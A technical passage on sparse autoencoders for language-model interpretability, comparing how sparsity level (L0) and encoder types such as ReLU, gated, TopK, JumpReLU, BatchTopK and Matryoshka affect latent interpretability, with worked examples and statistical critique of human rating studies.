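| Automated interpretability | Has latents that a judge can describe | Often low |
| Loss recovered | Preserves the model's predictions | High |
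| Feature absorption | Keeps general latents active on specific cases | High |
| RAVEL | Allows a change to one fact without changing others | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Has separate latents for separate categories | High, above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Has a single latent that identifies a known concept | Sometimes moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Allows the removal of one concept, such as gender, from a classifier | Sometimes moderate |

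RAVEL replaces some latents' activations on one word with their activations on another. For example, researchers might transfer values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the language model place Paris in Japan. The SAE scores well if the model makes this change but still gives French as the language spoken there. This requires separate latents for a city's country and its language.

In targeted probe perturbation, researchers train classifiers for several categories, such as dentists and accountants, then switch off the latents most relevant to one category. If the SAE separates the categories well, switching off the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy without changing the accountant classifier's.

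Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that an L0 above 400 gave the best results on these two tests, since most research uses values between 20 and 200. They suggest that when few latents are active, each one has to represent several concepts. However, such high values do not give the best results on the gender-removal test, which also measures separation.

They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all the tests. Someone who only wanted latents that are easy to describe might choose a lower value, and someone who wanted to edit individual facts might choose a much higher one.

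Interpretability scores may also be a better guide to usefulness in sparse SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares these scores with how well the SAEs perform at steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the language model's activations to change what it writes. The paper uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the SAE with the higher interpretability score always steers better and 0 if there is no relationship.

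The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at 80, and 0.18 at both 160 and 320. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of about 50 is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs come from three language models, so differences between the models could account for some of the correlation.

### High-frequency latents

Some latents are active on such a large share of tokens that it is hard to find anything specific the activating texts share. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents active on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs with 131,000 latents. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of them than gated SAEs, although the number fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. The researchers found that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable but become more interpretable as the SAE gets sparser. They don't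 give interpretability rates for these latents.

Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents (at most 79) were active this often. A uniform random sample of 1,000 latents would contain 0.6 of them on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. Even if all of them were uninterpretable, they would lower the interpretable-latent rate by at most 0.06 percentage points, far too little to detect in a sample of 1,000.

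High-frequency latents, those active on at least 10% of tokens, make up a much larger share of the latents active on a given token than of the whole dictionary. If there were 79 of them, an average of at least 7.9 would be active on each token. L0 was below 100 in these SAEs, so more than 7.9% of the active latents on an average token would be high-frequency ones.

The 0.06% figure doesn't apply to narrow dictionaries with a high L0. With 4,096 latents and 640 active per token, the average latent is active on 16% of tokens. Dead latents raise the average among the live ones. In the TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m with a nominal L0 of 640, only about 950 of 4,096 latents were live, so the average live latent was active on roughly two thirds of tokens. A random sample of live latents from such an SAE would be mostly high-frequency ones.

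Smaller differences in frequency also seem to matter. In their main experiment, Naihin and Stambler divided 1,000 latents per encoder into three groups by frequency. In the least frequent group, 22% to 24% of latents were interpretable, depending on the encoder, compared with 14% to 18% in the most frequent group.

Most of the 35-point decline between $K = 10$ and $K = 160$ must come from lower-frequency latents, though, because there are too few high-frequency latents to explain it. With 160 active latents per token, at most 1,600 latents, or 2.4% of the dictionary, can be active on more than 10% of tokens. Even if three quarters of the dictionary were dead, those 1,600 would be less than 10% of the live latents.

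### Mixed directions at a low L0

An SAE whose L0 is too low can reconstruct activations better by mixing features than by separating them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show this in *Sparse but Wrong* with artificial data, where the correct features are known.

Their argument works with just two features. Suppose activations contain only rain and wind, whose directions are the perpendicular unit vectors $r$ and $w$. Rain occurs alone on 20% of tokens, wind alone on 20%, both on 40% and neither on 20%, so a token has 1.2 features on average. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per token, and that latent's strength is the length of the activation along its direction.

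With the correct directions, the SAE reconstructs tokens with one feature perfectly. When both are present, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. If the rain latent's direction changes to $0.83r + 0.55w$ and the wind latent stays the same, the rain latent has a strength of 1.39 on a token with both features and reconstructs $1.15r + 0.77w$. The true activation is $r + w$, so the squared error is only 0.08. On a token with only rain, the reconstruction is $0.69r + 0.46w$, which wrongly includes some wind and has a squared error of 0.31.

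| Features present | Share of tokens | Error with correct directions | Error with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 20% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Wind only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Mixing cuts the average error by more than three quarters, so training favours it. If the SAE could use two latents on every token, the correct directions would give zero error, and mixing would have no advantage.

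Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for SAEs with any number of latents. Suppose latent $i$ is active on a token where feature $j$ is present but has no active latent. Tilting latent $i$'s direction by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ changes the squared error on that token by about

$$-2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On other tokens, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. Some mixing therefore always reduces the error, and training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

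The researchers confirmed this with five artificial features, of which two were present at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. One of the features tended to occur with each of the others, and this SAE mixed some of it into their latents. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that this feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

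In a larger experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at once. When an SAE was trained with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed multiple features. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two only on sparsity and reconstruction error would therefore choose the wrong one.

A judge may not notice this kind of mixing. In the rain example, the mixed latent is active on exactly the tokens that contain rain. On tokens with only wind, its pre-activation is 0.55, but the wind latent's is 1, and only one latent can be active. A judge would describe the mixed latent as "rain" and predict its activity perfectly, even though its direction is partly wind. With a JumpReLU encoder and a threshold of 0.5, the same latent would also be active on wind alone, and a judge would be more likely to notice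 the mixing.

This could explain why dictionaries with a low L0 get high interpretability scores. Automated tests check when a latent is active, whereas mixing affects its direction and may leave its strongest activations unchanged. Mixing is still a problem for steering, because adding the rain latent's direction would also push the language model towards wind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this contributes to the disappointing results of SAE steering.

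### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows how many features are truly present in a language model's activations, so researchers need an indirect way to tell whether L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between the latents' directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of latents, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the sum runs over all pairs. If an SAE mixes a common feature into many latents, their directions become more alike. For example, two latents with otherwise perpendicular directions have a cosine similarity of 0.09 if each has a component of 0.3 along the same feature. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017.

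The method has these steps:

1. Train several SAEs with the same width and different L0 values.
2. Calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each one.
3. Choose the L0 at which $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest. If the curve has a long flat stretch, choose the low end of it, just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply.
4. Check the choice against other tests, such as sparse probing, if labelled data is available.

On the artificial data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. For both models, the method gave an L0 of around 200, and sparse probing on over 100 tasks also worked best around that value. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0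 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

The evidence is less direct for language models than for the artificial data. The minimum can be broad, as it was at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, and the match with probing was weaker at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore consider the method better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding an exact optimum. Their language-model experiments also don't measure how easily a judge can describe random latents. The results are compatible with the finding that descriptions work best at $K = 10$, because a dictionary's activations can be easy to describe even when its directions are mixed.

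The best L0 also depends on width. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. If this holds for language models, comparing a narrow and a wide dictionary at the same L0 isn't entirely fair, because the wide one may be further below its best L0.

Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but the damage in the artificial data was less widespread. An SAE with an L0 of 18, where 11 was correct, still learned many features correctly. The damage was also easier to repair. An SAE that started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

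In Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some BatchTopK latents cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all its latents, while a JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each. This may be why the JumpReLU SAEs did much better at sparse probing when L0 was high.

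### One active latent per token

Like Gao and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues use the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 to show that sparsity and fidelity don't guarantee useful latents. Such an SAE could reveal little even if every latent were interpretable. For a finite example, suppose an activation vector records 20 independent yes-or-no properties of a token, such as whether it names a country, refers to North America or starts with C. An SAE that can use up to 20 latents per token needs only 20 in total, one for each property. An SAE with an L0 of 1 needs one for each of the $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of properties.

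Each of those million latents could have a clear and accurate description, such as "a country in North America that starts with C", so a random sample might be 100% interpretable. But "Canada" and "Mexico" would activate different latents, and nothing in the SAE's output would show that both are countries. To find out how the language model represents countries, a researcher would have to collect the half a million latents that include this property.

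Real SAEs have far more than one active latent per token, but a low L0 still encourages them, to some extent, to combine concepts in single latents. The interpretable share can therefore rise as L0 falls, even while the dictionary becomes less useful for finding the parts that make up activations.

### Training one SAE for several sparsity levels

The decline in interpretability at high L0 may depend on how the SAE is trained. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, describe a method called HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to work at every L0 up to a maximum. A standard TopK SAE with $K = 128$ only has to reconstruct the activation well with all 128 latents. HierarchicalTopK also measures the error with the strongest latent alone, with the two strongest, and so on, and minimises the average:

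$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. This loss rewards the SAE for putting as much information as possible into the strongest latents and using the weaker ones for refinements. Calculating the error at only every eighth value of $j$ worked just as well.

Balagansky and colleagues trained such an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and a maximum L0 of 128. They compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for L0 values of 32 and 128, using SAEBench's detection test:

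| Training method | Detection score at L0 of 128, compared with 32 |
|---|---|
| TopK, separate SAEs | Lower |
| BatchTopK, separate SAEs | Lower |
| HierarchicalTopK, one SAE | Almost identical |

The paper gives the scores only in a chart. The single SAE also reconstructed activations at least as well as the separate SAEs at every L0 tested up to 128, so it didn't maintain its score by reconstructing less accurately.

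This result complicates the case for a low L0. HierarchicalTopK uses the same directions at both levels, and each latent is active more often at 128, including on tokens where it activates only weakly. Its score did not fall, which suggests that extra weak activations do not always make latents harder to describe. The lower scores of the standard SAEs at 128 may therefore come partly from the directions they learn when the training loss measures only the reconstruction from all 128 active latents.

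The detection test may also miss some of the harm because it includes weak activations mainly by chance, among its random texts. Most HierarchicalTopK latents are active less often than those of a standard SAE with the same L0, so the test's bias towards rare latents raises their scores too. The experiment covers one layer of one language model, and Balagansky and colleagues note that human studies still need to confirm the automated scores.

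## Encoder type and interpretability

The encoder determines which latents are active on a token. ReLU SAEs tend to have many weak activations on texts unrelated to a latent's main meaning. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders can remove these, so their latents should be easier to interpret. A test on random activations supports this for TopK. Two blinded studies with human raters found no clear difference between encoders, but they were too small to rule out differences of ten percentage points, and neither gave much weight to the weak activations of ReLU latents.

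### False activations and shrinkage

A latent's pre-activation is rarely exactly zero when its concept is absent. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so other features present on a token push the pre-activation slightly up or down. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this in the gated paper with a toy model of a single latent. The version below has a rarer concept and less noise than theirs.

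Suppose a latent represents French, and 1% of tokens are French. On those tokens, the pre-activation averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On all other tokens it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it is slightly positive about half the time. If both distributions are normal, three encoders give these results:

| Rule | Tokens on which the latent is active | Share of those that are French | Average strength on French tokens |
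|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cut-off at 0 | 50.5% | 2% | 2.0 |
| ReLU, cut-off at 1 | 1.0% | 96% | 1.0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold at 1 | 1.0% | 96% | 2.0 |

With a cut-off at 0, the latent is active on half of all tokens, and only one in fifty of those tokens is French. Someone who read only its strongest activations would call it a clear latent for French, even though a random sample of its activations would contain almost no French.

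Lowering the ReLU encoder's offset by 1 removes nearly all the false activations but halves the strength on French tokens. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the average strength but make the differences between tokens twice as large as they should be, since pre-activations of 1.5 and 2.5 would give strengths of 1 and 3. JumpReLU avoids both problems because it leaves pre-activations above its threshold unchanged.

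The L1 penalty makes this trade-off unavoidable. If the correct strength of a latent on some token is $a$, and no other latent can take its place, the loss for a strength of $f$ is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is lowest at

$$f = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Activations below $\lambda/2$ become zero, and all others shrink by $\lambda/2$. Removing everything below 1 requires $\lambda = 2$, which also reduces every true activation by 1.

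Under a penalty on the number of active latents, switching the latent off adds $a^2$ to the loss through reconstruction error, while keeping it on at the correct strength adds $\lambda$. The latent should therefore be on whenever $a$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A $\lambda$ of 1 removes activations below 1 and leaves stronger ones unchanged. The L1 penalty also does little to discourage weak activations, because it is a twentieth as large for an activation of 0.1 as for one of 2, whereas a penalty on the number of active latents is the same for both.

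In practice, part of a weak pre-activation is noise that other latents already account for. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how training sets the threshold in that case. For latent $i$, the threshold $\theta_i$ stops moving when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\middle|\; \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\right] = \lambda$$

The left side is the average increase in reconstruction error from switching the latent off on tokens where its pre-activation equals the threshold. (Here, $\hat{x}$ includes the latent at half strength.) If these borderline activations are mostly noise, removing them increases the error very little, so the left side is smaller than $\lambda$ and the threshold rises. A latent with a noisy pre-activation therefore gets a higher threshold than one with a clean signal.

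Shrinkage, unlike false activations, should have little effect on interpretability. It leaves the order of a latent's activations unchanged, so the same texts still activate the latent most strongly. A simulation score is a correlation, so halving every activation does not change it. Detection scores depend only on whether the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting whether a latent is active captures most of what there is to predict about it, because it is off on nearly every token.

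### Human ratings of gated and ReLU latents

The gated encoder does remove shrinkage. To measure it, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ minimizes the squared error, so a value of 0.8 means the reconstructions are about 20% too small. One comparison used SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the language model Pythia-2.8B. At layer 12, $\gamma$ was 0.80 for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 24 and 0.99 for a gated SAE with an L0 of 27.

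A blinded study on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B compared the interpretability of gated and ReLU latents. Each of twelve sets of ratings, five for Pythia and seven for Gemma, covered every combination of layer and site with trained SAEs. One Gemma rater judged two latents from each SAE, and the others judged one. This gave 150 ratings for Pythia and 192 for Gemma, or 171 pairs in which the same rater judged a gated and a ReLU latent from the same layer and site of the same model. Raters answered "no", "maybe" or "yes", which count as 0, 1 and 2 in the table. Positive differences favour the gated encoder.

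| Site | Mean difference | 90% confidence interval | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

A difference of 0.13 would arise if raters scored 13 in 100 latents one step higher, for instance "yes" instead of "maybe". Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents, but can't say for certain whether gated latents are better. The separate results for the two models were also inconclusive.

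The study could easily have missed a real advantage of this size. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the observed difference has to reach about 0.13 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true difference were 0.13, a repeat of the study would give a significant result only about half the time.

The exception is the MLP outputs, which come from the layers that process each token separately. The gated encoder did clearly better there, and the result would remain significant after correcting for testing three sites. But the researchers broke the results down by site only in a follow-up analysis, and the evidence that the gap differs between sites is weaker (p = 0.047). The comparison at this site is worth repeating with more ratings.

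Shrinkage probably doesn't explain the gap at the MLP outputs, because it was worse at the attention outputs, where raters saw almost no difference between the encoders. Among the ReLU SAEs for Pythia, $\gamma$ was between 0.88 and 0.99 for MLP outputs and between 0.75 and 0.93 for attention outputs, apart from one attention-output SAE that had almost no active latents.

Three features of the study limit what it can show about false activations:

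- Raters had to decide whether an explanation fitted the latent's behaviour "in particular for its highest activating examples". A ReLU latent like the one for French would pass this test despite being active on half of all tokens.
- The ReLU dictionaries had 50% more latents, to make up for the extra computation that gated SAEs need in training. Wider dictionaries tend to get higher automated scores, so this may have helped the ReLU encoder.
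- The researchers matched the pairs by model, layer, site and rater, but not by L0.

Raters also differed in their judgements (p = 0.01 across the two models), although they didn't all see the same mix of Pythia and Gemma latents. This study compared latents within each rater, which removes differences in how generous the raters are.

### Different directions and a lower L0

Gated SAEs also learn different directions from ReLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed this on a single-layer language model by freezing the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU SAE and training only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the fidelity gap between the two encoders, so most of the gated SAE's improvement must have come from better directions. Changing the encoder can therefore change what the latents represent, as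 well as which of their activations are kept.

Better fidelity may help interpretability indirectly. At many sites, gated SAEs need only half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same loss recovered. The attention SAEs at layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B are a clear case:

| Encoder | Width | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 196,608 | 24 | 58.5% |
| ReLU | 196,608 | 75 | 72.8% |
| Gated | 131,072 | 27 | 73.1% |

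Automated interpretability scores usually rise as L0 falls. Even if the two encoders had equally interpretable latents at every L0, a gated SAE that recovers 73% of the loss with 27 active latents would probably have clearer latents than a ReLU SAE that needs 75. Comparisons at equal L0 leave out this advantage. Some of it may come from weak ReLU activations that add to L0 without contributing much to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that researchers could prune these after training using little compute, with unclear effects on interpretability.

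### TopK and ReLU on random activations

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU on randomly chosen activations, where false activations should show up. They used N2G, which describes a latent by short token patterns. For SAEs of the same width and similar L0, the patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. Precision was slightly lower for TopK, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value.

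False activations reduce recall the most, because N2G builds its patterns from one random set of activations and tests them on another. If the French latent had a threshold of 0, nearly all of its activations would be noise from unrelated texts, and patterns from one set would rarely match the other. With a threshold of 1, nearly all would come from French text, and common French words would appear in both sets.

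The lower precision means that TopK latents were slightly more likely to be off where the patterns predicted activity. One possible reason is that a TopK latent switches off whenever enough other latents on the same token have higher pre-activations, even if the token fits its usual pattern. The gain in recall outweighed the loss in precision. For example, if the patterns for ReLU latents had a recall of 40% and a precision of 60%, those for TopK latents would have about 60% and 54%. The F1 score, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, would rise from 48% to 57%.

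This is the most direct evidence that encoder type affects how well a simple description fits a latent's whole range of activations. It comes from GPT-2 small, and part of the gain could be due to more latents for fixed phrases, which N2G is biased towards.

Gao and colleagues also checked that TopK avoids shrinkage. They fixed the set of latents that the encoder activated, then adjusted their strengths to get the best reconstruction. This raised the strengths of ReLU latents on average, while the adjustments to TopK latents were smaller and went equally in both directions. Even after the adjustment, ReLU SAEs reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs. Correcting the strengths therefore accounts for only part of TopK's improvement over ReLU, as with the gated encoder.

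TopK SAEs also generally had single latents that performed better on Gao and colleagues' 61 classification tasks, though this test doesn't measure how interpretable the typical latent is.

### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B

In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic compared the newer TopK and gated SAEs with standard ones. According to the JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, TopK and gated latents were similarly interpretable, though TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents. An Anthropic evaluation from August 2024, however, found that most SAE variants perform comparably and do better than the standard ReLU SAE, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

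The JumpReLU paper has the largest human study, in which five people gave 405 ratings of latents from 81 gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Unlike in the gated study, raters saw texts from the full range of activation strengths, so they were more likely to notice false activations. But the study included no ReLU SAEs, and all three of its encoders have some way of removing weak activations, so the false-activation argument doesn't predict a large difference between them.

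Rajamanoharan and colleagues found similar shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no" ratings for all three encoders, which they chart with 95% confidence intervals. They conclude that JumpReLU latents are as interpretable as the others, but the data support only the weaker claim that the study found no difference. The chance of finding a significant difference depends on the size of the true gap between two encoders. The table shows this chance for several gaps, assuming rates near 60% and independent ratings.

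| True gap | 135 ratings per encoder | 1,000 ratings per encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13% | 63% |
| 10 points | 39% | over 99% |
| 15 points | 71% | over 99% |
| 20 points | 92% | over 99% |

With 135 ratings per encoder, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 17 percentage points. It would probably have detected a gap of 20 points, but would more often than not have missed a gap of 10. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a 10-point gap means about 13,000 more interpretable latents, enough to influence a researcher's choice of encoder.

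To conclude that two encoders are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. The published intervals treat the ratings as independent draws, but every rater judged a latent from each encoder at each layer, site and L0 level, so the ratings form 135 matched sets. A paired analysis of these data, like the one in the gated study, might detect smaller gaps.

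The simulation scores come from a far larger sample, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Here Rajamanoharan and colleagues did find that JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher mean correlation than gated ones, but scores varied far more within each encoder type than between types. The paper shows the means in a chart and calls the improvement "small but notable".

With roughly 51,000 latents per encoder, even a very small difference in means is unlikely to come from sampling latents. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is only about 0.004. The main uncertainty lies elsewhere:

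- The means combine SAEs with five or six different L0 levels. Rajamanoharan and colleagues varied L0 in these gated and JumpReLU SAEs by changing the sparsity coefficient, which doesn't fix L0 exactly, so the mix of L0 values need not be the same for both. Because L0 affects automated scores, a small difference in the mix could produce a small difference in the means.
- Latents from the same SAE are not independent. There are only about 51 SAEs per encoder, spread over nine combinations of layer and site. If the average scores of individual SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin of error would be about 0.02.
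- The judge wrote and tested each description on the same texts.

Scores also varied by layer and site, and were lowest at layer 20, the middle of the three layers, and for attention outputs. The study covers only Gemma 2 9B, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar interpretability results.

The encoders may differ more in how many latents are usable. With the original gated training method, around 40% of latents at layer 20 were dead, compared with a few for TopK and JumpReLU. If 60% of live latents were interpretable for every encoder, raters who judged only live latents would see no difference, but the rate over all latents would be 36% for this gated SAE and almost 60% for the others. A modified sparsity penalty for gated SAEs, which weights each latent's strength by the length of its direction, avoids most of these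 dead latents without the periodic resets that the original method needs.

### BatchTopK

Unlike gated and JumpReLU encoders, TopK activates exactly $K$ latents on every token, including tokens that carry little information. If only five latents are relevant to a token and $K$ is 32, the other 27 are active only because they had the next-highest pre-activations, so their activations could be hard to interpret.

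BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the encoder keeps the $n \times K$ largest activations, wherever they occur. Suppose that $K$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens with four latents each:

| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 |
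| Second token | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9 |

TopK and BatchTopK both keep four activations in total. TopK drops a strong activation of 2.0 on the first token and keeps a weak one of 0.4 on the second, while BatchTopK keeps the 2.0 and drops the 0.4.

During training, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward in later use. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold once training is over:

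$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$, so $\theta$ is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold $\theta$ for every latent.

BatchTopK SAEs use this flexibility. In one, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text token, which contains little information. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0 on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

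Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expect BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are similar. BatchTopK might do slightly better, given the argument about uninformative tokens, but its single threshold could also be too low for latents with noisy pre-activations and too high for others.

### SAEBench's scores by encoder

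SAEBench provides interpretability scores for seven types of SAE, including ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, all trained on the same data. It scores 1,000 latents per SAE, so it can detect much smaller differences than the human studies can. Karvonen and colleagues focus on their Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65,000 latents, where the types are easiest to tell apart. They report the interpretability scores only in charts.

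Karvonen and colleagues emphasise differences on tests other than automated interpretability. ReLU SAEs did worse than all the other types on five of the eight metrics: loss recovered, absorption, gender removal and the two tests of whether researchers can change one fact or category without affecting others. Matryoshka SAEs were best on five metrics at the usual L0 values of 40 to 200, again not including automated interpretability. A researcher who chose an encoder by automated interpretability scores alone could therefore miss large differences in how well encoders separate concepts.

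The ranking of the encoders also changes from test to test. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstructions, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Yet Matryoshka SAEs were better than BatchTopK at separating concepts, and P-annealing SAEs had less absorption than gated ones. With an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs had the best single latents for known concepts.

SAEBench's result on interpretability doesn't contradict the N2G evidence against ReLU. SAEBench's test oversamples strong activations and includes weak ones mainly by chance, whereas N2G samples all its activations at random, so weak ones count as much as strong ones.

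### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in December 2024, take their name from Russian nesting dolls. The dictionary consists of nested parts, each of which includes the previous one. The first part might hold the first 4,000 latents, the second the first 16,000, and the third all 65,000. In SAEBench's version, a training step works like this:

1. The encoder calculates all the pre-activations and selects the active latents by the BatchTopK rule.
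2. The decoder reconstructs each activation vector using only the active latents in the first part of the dictionary.
3. It repeats this with the second part, and so on up to the whole dictionary.
4. The reconstruction errors from all the parts add up to the loss, and training adjusts the SAE to reduce it.

If the parts end at latents $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_J = M$, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(x)\,d_i \right\rVert_2^2$$

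The loss of a Matryoshka SAE sums several reconstruction errors. The first latents contribute to every term in this sum, and the last ones only to the final term. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest, which favours general concepts that apply to many tokens. Later latents can add detail. HierarchicalTopK also sums several reconstruction errors, but it orders the active latents by how strongly they activate on each token, whereas the order in a Matryoshka SAE is fixed.

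This discourages feature absorption. Take the example of pigs and mammals, where the activation vector on the word "pig" is $m + p$, the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose the first part of the dictionary contains the mammal latent, and the pig latent comes later. The squared errors on "pig" are:

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First part only | 1 | 2 |
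| Whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

Without absorption, the mammal latent is active on "pig", so the first part reconstructs $m$ and misses only $p$, for an error of 1. With absorption, the mammal latent is off and the first part reconstructs nothing, so the error is the squared length of $m + p$, which is 2. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the bottom-level error, which is zero either way, so absorption reduces the number of active latents without increasing the error. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the loss every time the word occurs. This protection fails if both latents belong to the same part of the dictionary, since they then appear together in every reconstruction.

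Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs outperformed other types by 30% to 40% on absorption and gender removal, two measures of concept separation. Unlike most other types, Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on gender removal as dictionaries grew. Their advantage over other types often disappeared at an L0 above 200, however, and on gender removal it didn't appear in the smaller model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

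Description scores should change much less, for two reasons. In the example above, the first part holds only a sixteenth of the dictionary, so about 940 of 1,000 randomly sampled latents would come from the later parts, where latents have less need to be general. Description scores also rarely reflect the gaps that absorption leaves in general latents, so they hardly improve when Matryoshka training closes those gaps.

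As a tradeoff, Matryoshka SAEs have slightly less accurate reconstructions than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0. They are trained partly to make the early latents useful without the rest, although the whole dictionary is available in normal use.

### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's second public collection of SAEs, which combines Matryoshka training with the JumpReLU encoder. The two are compatible because Matryoshka training changes the loss, while JumpReLU is a rule for selecting latents.

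Absorption is a likely reason for the change. It increased with width in the first Gemma Scope but only slightly in SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs, and the new collection again includes dictionaries with a million latents. McDougall and colleagues also used the nested structure to build SAEs that cover several layers at once. They started with the first latents from each single-layer dictionary, leaving out those that closely matched a latent from an earlier layer.

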